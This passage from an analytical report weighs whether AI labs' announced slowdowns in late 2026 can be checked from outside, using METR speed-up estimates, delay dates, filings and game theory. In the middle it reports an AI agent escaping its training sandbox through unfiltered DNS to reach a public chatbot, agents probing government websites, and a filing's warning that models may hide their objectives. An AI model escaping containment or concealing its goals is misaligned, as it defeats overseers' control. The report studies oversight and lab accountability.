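| OpenAI's delegated tasks | Unaided success on 2–4 hour tasks | 46%, from 23% | Researchers choose the tasks |
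| OpenAI's staff survey | Value of agents to a team | 40% of headcount | Hypothetical question |
| METR's assessment | Capability speed-up | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Much of the evidence is secret |

METR has warned about self-reports before. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, since people can finish a task much faster without producing much more value.

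The choice of tasks can bias an estimate in either direction. OpenAI's researchers presumably delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, so the agent's success rate on all research tasks would be lower than its rate on delegated ones. In a METR experiment, developers knew that METR might forbid AI on any task they submitted, and some chose their tasks with that in mind. One told METR (2026) how painful it would be to lose AI on a particular task. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate AI's value.

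The companies also decide which of their own figures to publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant research speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In a private version that METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

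METR's assessment is the most useful of these for setting a baseline, despite the redactions. It measures the models' progress directly, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much of a task speed-up remains after the later steps. METR also controlled its own methods and conclusions.

### What an outsider could detect in one quarter

Outsiders can use METR's estimate to build a rough baseline without seeing a lab's plan. The invented lab's cycle used to last 26 weeks. If AI and other changes have doubled its pace, the cycle should now take 13 weeks, and the range of speedups from 1.3 to 3 times gives anything from 20 weeks down to 9. The lab's actual cycle of 19 weeks could therefore mean that it held back for ten weeks or finished a week early.

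This is still better than what outsiders had before. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Under that forecast, a lab running at 1.3 times its old pace would have seemed to be going as fast as it could. Under METR's central estimate, the same lab is 35% slower than it could have been.

We can use the AECI to work out how large a slowdown would show up in 13 weeks. The recent trend is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15 points a year, or 3.8 a quarter. An unrestrained Anthropic should therefore gain:

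- 4.9 points in a quarter at 1.3 times the old rate
- 7.6 points at twice the old rate
- 11.4 points at three times the old rate

Assuming the scores are exact, an outsider could be fairly confident of a slowdown only if the quarter's gain fell below 4.9 points. That is 35% below the central estimate, equivalent to stopping all progress for about four and a half weeks. If Anthropic's unrestrained pace were three times the old one, Anthropic could cut its progress by more than half and the gain would still fall within the range.

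Real scores have errors too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its own index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or roughly 3.4 points either way. If the AECI is about as precise and the errors are independent, the difference between two models is uncertain by 3.4 × √2 = 4.8 points. Combining this with the 2.7 points between the central baseline and its lower end gives

√(4.8² + 2.7²) = 5.5 points.

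An outsider could confidently call it a slowdown only if the gain dropped from 7.6 points to about 2. That 72% cut is equivalent to stopping all progress for more than nine of the 13 weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay affects only pretraining, so it would reduce the gain by much less.

Waiting longer makes smaller slowdowns detectable, but only up to a point. Over a year, the expected gain grows to about 30 points while the error in the scores stays at 4.8, so the smallest detectable slowdown falls from 72% to 38%. It can't fall much further, because the uncertainty about the unrestrained pace grows with the gain.

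The baseline will also go out of date. METR estimated Anthropic's pace for October 2026, and each new model may speed up research further. If AI would have raised the unrestrained pace to three times the old rate by next autumn, a lab that stayed at twice the old rate would be moving a third slower than it could have. An outsider still using METR's figure would see no slowdown.

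## Checking a reported delay against other explanations

A six-week delay is too short to show up in measurements of how fast models are improving, so outsiders have to judge it by checking whether the lab had a run ready to start and held it back for the reason it gave. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowdowns this autumn. Anthropic gave the length of its slowdown but few details of how it reached the decision, while OpenAI described the incident behind its pause in detail but didn't give the length.

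### What the two companies reported

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic decided its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The main purpose was to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei adds that the delay wasn't prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

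Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work indefinitely. The company is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders. According to Gangwar, it has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Anthropic did not announce a halt to RL or to its other research.

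OpenAI's pause followed an AI agent's escape on 20 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, describes how the agent reached a public chatbot while training on search tasks. It was able to do so because OpenAI had not properly filtered DNS traffic, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the developer service continued as usual. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training.

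Altman and Brockman returned to the episode in their essay of 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin does not report how long the pause lasted or give an estimate of the cost.

OpenAI had disclosed more about its August slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the slowdown's length (two weeks), the stage affected (RL) and the models involved (the latest ones intended for deployment). It also listed what OpenAI had not yet restarted, including its largest planned RL run and a significant number of Astra workloads. Outsiders still couldn't check any of this, but someone with access to OpenAI's records would have known what to look for. The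 hold on the largest run may have mattered more than the two-week pause, but OpenAI didn't publish that run's planned start date, so outsiders can't work out how late it was.

### What the dates establish

As we saw when comparing baselines, a move from November to January could be a delay of anything from about 4.6 to 13 weeks. The only evidence that narrows this range is Anthropic's own statement that the delay was at least six weeks, which rules out only 55 of the 930 (30 × 31) possible pairs of November and January dates.

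The phrase is more informative if Amodei meant that the delay would be close to six weeks. In that case Anthropic planned to start the run between 20 and 30 November and will now start it between 1 and 11 January. A run due on 1 November would be nearly nine weeks late even if it started on 1 January, and Amodei would have had good reason to mention the larger number. The last third of November is therefore the most natural guess for the original date. If it is right, at most ten days of the delay had passed when Amodei announced it, and Anthropic had only promised the rest.

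We can infer even less from the dates about OpenAI's pause. It presumably began between the escape on 20 September and the announcement on 25 September. The Associated Press was still reporting it on 26 September, and Altman and Brockman wrote about it in the past tense on 30 November. If it was over by then, it lasted between one day and ten weeks. One commenter in StanislavKrym's thread thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay. That could be right, but a one-week pause would fit the public dates equally well.

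### Other explanations for the same dates

A lab could truthfully report either of these slowdowns, with correct dates, even if it would have waited anyway. The table lists the main explanations other than deliberate restraint, and the internal records that could distinguish them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate restraint | The run was ready, and only safety work held it up | A dated approval of the run, then minutes of a decision to postpone it |
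| Natural gap between runs | No firm start date; the chips were already going to RL | Cluster bookings made before the decision |
| Late chips or data centres | The new start date follows the hardware; other large jobs wait too | Delivery and commissioning dates |
| Unready training method | Trial runs were still failing; pretraining experts stayed on the problem | Trial results from before the decision |
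| Commercial or political timing | The launch plan changed first, or the launch date never moved | Launch calendars from before and after |
| Response to an incident | Work stopped suddenly and resumed after a repair | The incident log and the time of the stop order |

A natural gap between pretraining runs is the hardest of these explanations to rule out for Anthropic, because a lab that has just pretrained a model can use its chips for RL on that model next. Records of chip use during the delay wouldn't settle the question, since a lab that had really postponed a run would also use the chips for RL. Bookings made before the delay are more useful. Anthropic gave something up if it had reserved a large cluster for pretraining from late November and then cancelled the reservation, but not if it had always meant to run RL on that cluster until January.

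The staff transfers are some evidence that the delay was more than a natural gap between pretraining runs. Some of the people who moved earlier came from the RL team, and a lab heading into a busy period of RL would want to keep them there. But a gap between runs is also the easiest time to reassign pretraining staff. The transfers would be stronger evidence if the transferred staff were still working on safety several months after the new run began.

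Hardware delays are hard to classify because hardware can be late for safety reasons. Anthropic set up its restricted clusters to protect its models from theft. If it required the next model to train on one of them, and that cluster wouldn't be ready until January, the run was waiting for both hardware and security. Someone checking the records would need to find out whether an ordinary cluster was available in November.

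OpenAI was short of computing power in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan about two weeks before the pause. A company in that position could benefit from moving chips from training to serving customers. If OpenAI did so, its cluster records would show the switch in late September. But a shortage doesn't explain the pause very well, because OpenAI acted within days of an escape and also stopped evaluations, which would be an odd way to free up chips. The shortage could still mean that OpenAI gave up less by pausing than Altman and Brockman imply.

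Training methods are also often late. A lab with a stubborn bug in its pretraining code would be tempted to call the wait a safety delay. But it would normally keep its pretraining experts on the problem, and Anthropic moved some of its own to other work. Trial runs from before the decision to delay would be the best evidence of whether the training methods were ready. Later runs are harder to interpret, because researchers who know they have six more weeks may use all of them even if they could finish sooner.

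OpenAI's abandoned run shows how hard it can be to separate safety concerns from ordinary engineering ones. The agent was supposed to find information, but it consulted someone else's chatbot, even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind. This behaviour is unsafe, but it also makes the model bad at its job, so OpenAI might have scrapped the run even if it had cared only about the product.

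Commercial or political timing is a better explanation for a delayed release than for a delayed start to pretraining, because months of work separate the start of a run from any launch. It deserves more attention where Anthropic has held back finished models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among the company's voluntary safety practices. One commenter suspected that the six-week pretraining delay was fake because it would end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats. That timing is weak evidence, since almost any delay into January would match it.

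### When an incident explains the pause

Amodei denies that an incident caused Anthropic's delay, and little public evidence contradicts him. Nolan reports that there were rumours the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though some experts thought they were overblown. According to Gangwar, Anthropic has since published the work and said it has no real-world consequences. An incident log could still show an incident that the public hasn't heard about.

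OpenAI openly attributes its pause to incidents. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic on this point. It is less clear which incident prompted the pause. The essay points to the sandbox escape of 20 September. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal websites over the summer.

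The date of the stop order would help show why OpenAI stopped the work. If it stopped on 20 September, it was almost certainly reacting to the escape. If it waited until the 25th, it may have spent five days investigating or been reacting to the prospect of bad publicity. Minutes of the decision could show which.

A pause after an incident is deliberate, so it can count as pacing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered its two-week August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". But any competent operator would stop a system that had broken out and repair the hole it escaped through, so only the part of such a pause that goes beyond the repair is informative.

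OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company blocked the DNS weakness at two separate layers and considered the escape less severe than earlier incidents, yet it stopped training, evaluation and tool use across its newest models. This was a serious act of caution if the pause outlasted the repair by several weeks, but little more than maintenance if it outlasted the repair by a day. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which doesn't help an outsider work out when the pause ended or whether it ended too soon.

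When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before development could continue normally, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had published that framework before it found the problem, so it could not have invented the requirement to excuse a late model. But following a rule shows less willingness to hold back than going beyond it would.

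Anthropic appears to have gone beyond its earlier position. In August it said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. By November it wanted a higher standard, but when Amodei announced the delay, he didn't specify what that standard was or when Anthropic adopted it. If minutes showed that the company raised its standard and then delayed a run that was otherwise ready, they would strongly support his account. But if the run had already slipped when the standard went up, the safety reason would look like it was added later.

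### Delays with several causes

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A run can't begin until its chips, its training method and its safety work are all ready, so the delay due to safety is only the time that the run spent waiting for safety alone:

deliberate delay = actual start − the latest of (planned start, chips ready, method ready)

Suppose a lab planned a training run for 23 November and started it on 4 January, six weeks late. The chips were ready on 30 November, but researchers didn't finish the training method until 14 December. The run would therefore have been three weeks late even without safety work, which added the other three weeks. The lab could truthfully announce that it had delayed a run by six weeks and used the time for safety. Its staff might not consider this misleading, particularly if they had worked hard on safety for all six weeks.

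This calculation can also be unfair to a lab. If managers postponed the run in early November, the researchers might have finished the method late because nobody needed it sooner. An assessor would have to estimate when they would have finished under the original deadline, and no single record is enough to establish that.

### The safety-washing objection

Safety-washing means presenting an ordinary business decision as an act of caution. The reader in StanislavKrym's thread who suggested a natural gap was asking whether anyone could rule it out. Nobody there produced a record ruling it out, but other commenters gave reasons to believe Anthropic.

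One reply was that Anthropic had taken several demanding steps together. This is the better argument, because a lab that wanted only a headline could have announced the delay without moving senior staff. But steps taken together aren't independent evidence. Suppose an outsider begins with even odds that Anthropic held back a run that was ready, and thinks each of three steps (the transfers, the security fixes and the restricted clusters) is twice as likely if it did. Treating the steps as independent gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If all three followed from a single decision to strengthen security and alignment, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the odds are nearer 2 to 1, or 67%.

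Even a factor of two is generous for the security work. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so it has strong commercial reasons to protect them whether or not it is slowing down. The figure of 18,000 is also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

The staff transfers are more persuasive because they take people away from building better models. But Anthropic can transfer staff without postponing a pretraining run. After the summer's incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, according to 北京商报, and announced no delay to pretraining. The transfers are therefore good evidence that Anthropic is putting more effort into safety, but only modest evidence that a run was ready to start in November.

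Another commenter argued that secretly racing ahead despite a public promise would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. This seems right about an outright lie, because many people at Anthropic would presumably know if there had never been a November run or if nobody had changed teams. Some former staff are willing to criticise the company in public. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned over AI safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November.

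Staff are much less likely to expose a flattering selection of facts than an outright lie. An employee who believes the run would have slipped by three weeks anyway would disagree only with how the delay was described. Staff also kept the original November date confidential until Amodei published it, and they could keep any doubts about that date confidential too. Only a few days have passed since the announcement, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of leaks.

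A third commenter thought Anthropic wouldn't fake a pause because it would lose trust for very minor gains. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that six weeks is a very substantial delay. If six weeks of progress is worth a lot, a lab could gain a lot by secretly keeping it. If it is worth little, the lab has little reason to cheat but also gives up little by pausing. Trust could still be worth more than six weeks of progress, which would give Anthropic a good reason to be honest. But that reason depends on outsiders' ability to detect a fake pause, which is poor for now.

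The evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its delay, but the company may have exaggerated it, since it might have waited for part of the six weeks anyway. The sequence of events makes it very likely that OpenAI stopped work for safety reasons, but nobody outside the company can tell how much work it lost.

### Whether six weeks is a long delay

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. We can compare the delay with those gaps:

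- a two-month lead over a US rival: 69% of the lead
- a three-month lead: 46%
- a four-month lead: 35%
- a lead over Chinese models of 6 to 12 months: between 23% and 12%

"Rarely more than" describes the upper end, so the usual gap between US labs is smaller. After a six-week delay, a lab that was a month ahead would be two weeks behind. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, Amodei's description is fair relative to its US rivals. The delay is much less dramatic relative to China. One commenter suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI now worry less about Chinese labs because the two companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. If so, they now have less to lose by slowing down.

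However, Amodei compares a delay in starting a training run with a lead in finished models. The two are equal only if the next model is delayed by the full six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and doing RL in the meantime, which is why a similar delay in the AI Futures Project's model changed when dangerous capabilities arrive by a few days. If the next model were delayed by a third of the six weeks, Anthropic would lose two weeks, or 15% of a three-month lead. The company could reasonably call that a sacrifice, but hardly a very substantial one.

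How far a delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors also depends on whether they slowed down too. If OpenAI's September pause set it back by three weeks, a full six-week delay would set Anthropic back only three weeks relative to OpenAI, while Google and the other labs would gain six weeks on Anthropic. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers unless they know how long OpenAI's pause lasted.

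January will be a somewhat better test because Anthropic has now announced a date in advance, though only to the month. If the company decides that its security or alignment still isn't good enough and waits until March, outsiders will know that it waited at least four weeks past a published deadline. They will still depend on Anthropic, or on the evaluators inside it, to learn when the run began.

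## Comparing the statements with fundraising, spending and releases

Anthropic had to disclose its finances this autumn to sell shares to the public, so outsiders now know far more about its money than about its training runs. While Amodei was calling for slower development, the company raised more than $100 billion and made very large commitments to buy computing power. Critics conclude that the company can't be sincere about wanting to slow down.

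OpenAI has disclosed much less. According to PitchBook (2026), it had also filed a confidential prospectus by the summer, but nobody can make the same comparison for OpenAI until it publishes one.

### What Anthropic raised, earned and promised to spend

| Date in 2026 | Calls for slowing | Money, contracts and models |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic agrees large compute deals with Amazon, and with Google and Broadcom |
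| 28 May | | Anthropic announces $65 billion of new investment at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | | Anthropic files a confidential draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic argues that the world needs the option to pause | |
| June to August | Staff of several labs sign the July statement | US export controls take two Claude models off the market for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
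| 26 October | | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 2 November | | An amended prospectus puts its commitments at $895.4 billion |
| 18–20 November | | Anthropic sells its shares |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay, with the six-week delay | |

The usual figure for Anthropic's share offering, about $81 billion, covers only the 980 million shares priced at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. The offering raised $93.5 billion in total, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately, so Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion before fees.

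Anthropic could have raised less. The day before the company set its share price, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of that range. Demand was evidently strong, and the company chose to raise a third more.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

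Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is almost entirely for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of it is due in the 12 months after 30 September and that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total.

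inter.capital gives dates for three of the largest deals. In April Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. In the same month it arranged for Google and Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 to 2031 (gigawatts measure the power the chips draw). It also rents two of SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

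There is less evidence on hiring. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June. The company is now moving about 100 people, or about 2% of that total, to safety and related work. They must be a larger share of the staff who build models, but Anthropic hasn't said how many people do that work or how many it is hiring to replace those being moved.

Releases are so far a poor test of whether the labs are slowing down. Several models came out late before Amodei's September essay, but the government caused some of the longest delays, including a complete suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). After the essay, OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google announced its leap in Gemini. If the largest pretraining runs take three or four months, a run that began on the day of the essay would still be unfinished,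 so the autumn's big models rely on pretraining that started earlier. Their release shows that the labs didn't hold back finished models for long, but it doesn't show whether they have slowed work on the next ones.

### What the prospectus tells investors

A prospectus deserves more weight than an essay on the same subject because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But it is also biased, since the company's lawyers want to mention every conceivable danger and promise as little as possible.

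Anthropic promised investors little on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators but that the rest of the pacing plan has to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also finds that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

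This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and five weeks after the prospectus appeared, proposed a law with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". The statements could be consistent if the company plans to automate much of its research but stop short of full automation, or if it plans to automate it fully unless a law stops everyone from doing so. The second reading fits the prospectus better, but it is much less cautious than "if at all".

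The filing openly describes some of the dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also warns that Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. As models get better at hiding their objectives, Anthropic may become worse at measuring how aligned they are. The November amendment added that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating its progress.

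Anthropic says in its S-1, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

The cover of the prospectus says only one thing about where the money goes, which is that Anthropic receives nothing from the shares its existing holders are selling. A more detailed statement would still be limited evidence of how much a lab will spend on safety, because a lab that earmarks $10 billion of new money for safety can move $10 billion of old money from safety to training.

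The cover does weaken one possible excuse for racing, that shareholders insist on it. The co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, so new shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock.

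### The argument from growth

The critics' case goes like this:

1. A lab that means to slow down would not raise money to speed up.
2. Anthropic is raising money to speed up.
3. So Anthropic does not mean to slow down.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the size of the offering can't establish the second premise, because the phrase "to speed up" makes it a claim about what the money is for. Removing the phrase would make the first premise false, since a lab that meant to slow down could still want money for other things.

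Serving customers, the most obvious other use for the money, accounted for about 20% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The balance may change as the customer base grows.

Even the 80% isn't all for speeding up development, since it covers alignment research, safety testing and work that mixes safety with capabilities, as well as capabilities research itself. Settling the question would require knowing how research compute is split between capabilities and safety. That split isn't public, and Anthropic stopped METR from checking it.

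An outsider needs to know both the share of research compute a lab uses for safety and the total, quarter by quarter, because capabilities research can grow even as the safety share rises. Suppose a lab has 10 units of research compute and uses 10% of it for safety, which leaves 9 units for capabilities. If it then doubles its compute and raises the safety share to 40%, it has 12 units for capabilities, a third more than before. It would have to raise the safety share to 55% to keep capabilities research at 9 units.

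Another problem for the second premise is that many of the contracts predate Amodei's September essay. Anthropic made the Amazon and Google–Broadcom deals five months earlier, so they are evidence of what the company wanted in April. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. Anthropic presumably has to pay the rest, roughly three-quarters of the total, whatever it now thinks about pacing.

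The critics would do better to look at the spending that Anthropic can still change. There are three cases of this in the filings:

- In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. A company that wanted to slow down could let such rentals lapse. About four-fifths of the quarter had passed when the September essay appeared, so the fourth-quarter figure will be the first real test.
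- Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. The increase probably reflects new purchases made this autumn.
- The SpaceX contract has its 90-day exit. Had Anthropic given notice on the day of Amodei's essay, it would be out by 11 December. The October prospectus still counted SpaceX's AI arm among its main suppliers.

None of this is decisive, because the labs could use all of these chips to serve customers. But a lab that renews expensive short rentals after calling for a slowdown is making a new choice, unlike one that is honouring a ten-year contract.

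The argument is better without the claim about intentions, because Anthropic's commitments make slowing down more expensive whatever it intends. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic also has staff and other costs. PitchBook calculates that the $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current rate. A company in that position will be reluctant to let its models fall behind.

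Anthropic's spending commitments don't put it under immediate pressure, though. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. With the new money it has about $249 billion, three and a half times the contractual payments due in the next year, so it won't need to race in 2027 to avoid running out of cash. The commitments will put pressure on it later in the decade, when it has spent the cash and the payments have grown.

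### Whether a lab can afford to slow alone

The labs' main defence is that a lab that slows down alone loses its position without making anyone safer. Anthropic argued in its June report that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one, according to a summary from Fudan University. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar in September that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

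The argument is easiest to see with two labs that each choose to pace or to race. In each cell of this table, the first number is how good the outcome is for Lab A and the second is how good it is for Lab B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Lab A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does Lab B. Each ends up with 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

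A lab in this position can race while asking for a common slowdown without contradicting itself. It wants to move from the bottom right of the table, where every lab races, to the top left, where every lab slows down, but it can't get there alone. Racing in the meantime is no more hypocritical than paying taxes under the current rules while campaigning to change them.

There is some evidence that the 0 for pacing alone is realistic. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of its recent Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Complaints about Anthropic's data retention and the usual summer lull may also have contributed. Still, if a few months of weaker models can slow a company's growth, a long pause that other labs don't join could hurt it much more.

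The defence that no lab can slow alone has limits. Anthropic did slow down alone, if its account of the six-week delay is right, and its shares went up. So a lab can slow somewhat on its own, and the defence can only mean that no lab can slow by much. The labs have not said how far one could slow alone.

The table is also based on the assumption that neither lab's speed affects the other's. But Amodei concedes in the November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading lab that held back would therefore slow its rivals a little, and its sacrifice would achieve slightly more than the table indicates.

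More importantly, the 4 for racing alone may be too high. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that should be reluctant to race ahead of a rival that has agreed to be careful. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Then Lab A still races if Lab B races (1 is better than 0), but it paces if Lab B paces (3 is better than 2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is assured that the other will too.

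In the first game, a lab that saw proof of its rival's slowdown would take advantage of it, so any agreement needs penalties. In the second, the lab would slow down too, so proof is enough. If lab leaders are as frightened as they say, they should be especially eager to see each other's development schedules and to show their own.

### Telling a reluctant racer from a determined one

The same behaviour also fits a lab that never intends to slow down. Call the lab in the first table a reluctant racer, and compare it with a determined racer, which would rather have everyone race than everyone pace:

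| Outcome for the lab | Reluctant racer | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 3 | 1 |
| Both labs race | 1 | 2 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 |
| It paces alone | 0 | 0 |
| What it does without an agreement | Races | Races |

A lab determined to keep racing may also call for a common slowdown. The call brings it good publicity and some recruits, and it loses nothing as long as the slowdown never happens. A slowdown looked fairly unlikely this autumn. President Trump had told reporters that the US was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the labs' calls as fearmongering.

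A binding agreement to pace would distinguish a reluctant racer from a determined one. Suppose both labs can sign one, with a penalty of 3 for breaking it. The reluctant racer would get 3 by keeping the agreement and 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking it, so it would keep it. It would therefore sign, because it gets only 1 from a race. The determined racer would refuse, because it would get 1 whether it kept or broke the agreement, and it gets 2 from a race.

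This test fails if the deal is unlikely ever to take effect. If the determined racer signs, it loses 1 point with probability *q*, the chance that the deal takes effect, so its expected loss is *q*. If the good publicity from signing is worth 0.2 points, it will sign whenever *q* is below 20%. A signature is therefore informative only when the lab thinks there is a real chance it will have to slow down.

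Anthropic's conditional June promise has this weakness. Its condition can't yet be met, so *q* is close to zero and either kind of lab could have made the promise. A more informative promise would name a trigger that outsiders could check and that might well happen within a year. For example, a lab could promise to delay its next pretraining run by 60 days if embedded evaluators at two rival labs confirm that those labs have delayed theirs by as long, and agree in advance to let its own evaluators publish the result.

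Anthropic's abandoned 2023 pledge to pause had a checkable trigger. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge. By May 2026, three months after dropping it, Anthropic was worth more than 200 times as much. Whatever the merits of its stated reasons, this sequence is what one would expect if a lab reconsidered its promise once a pause became expensive.

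There may be a third kind of lab, which races now and intends to slow down later. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. Such a lab would be sincere about pacing and still raise all the money it could. The plan's weak point is the lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month. If so, the full six-week delay would already exceed it, leaving no time for alignment research when it mattered most.

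A lab of this kind could distinguish itself from one determined to race by writing down now the capability level at which it will stop and the conditions for continuing. If it won't, outsiders have no reason to think "later" means any particular time.

### Marketing, regulatory capture and protecting a lead

Critics also offer explanations for why a lab would call for a slowdown it didn't want. These are best considered separately, because the evidence for each is different and some of the explanations contradict each other.

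One possible explanation for the labs' warnings about danger is that they are advertising. A product that might escape and take over the internet sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes the suggestive timing of Anthropic's case for a pause, which it published three days after filing its draft prospectus. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, accuses Anthropic's executives of having "two faces". In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that they warn the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Tangermann's *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (2026) cites the writer Cory Doctorow's suspicion that the industry and the press have exaggerated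 the summer's hacking incidents.

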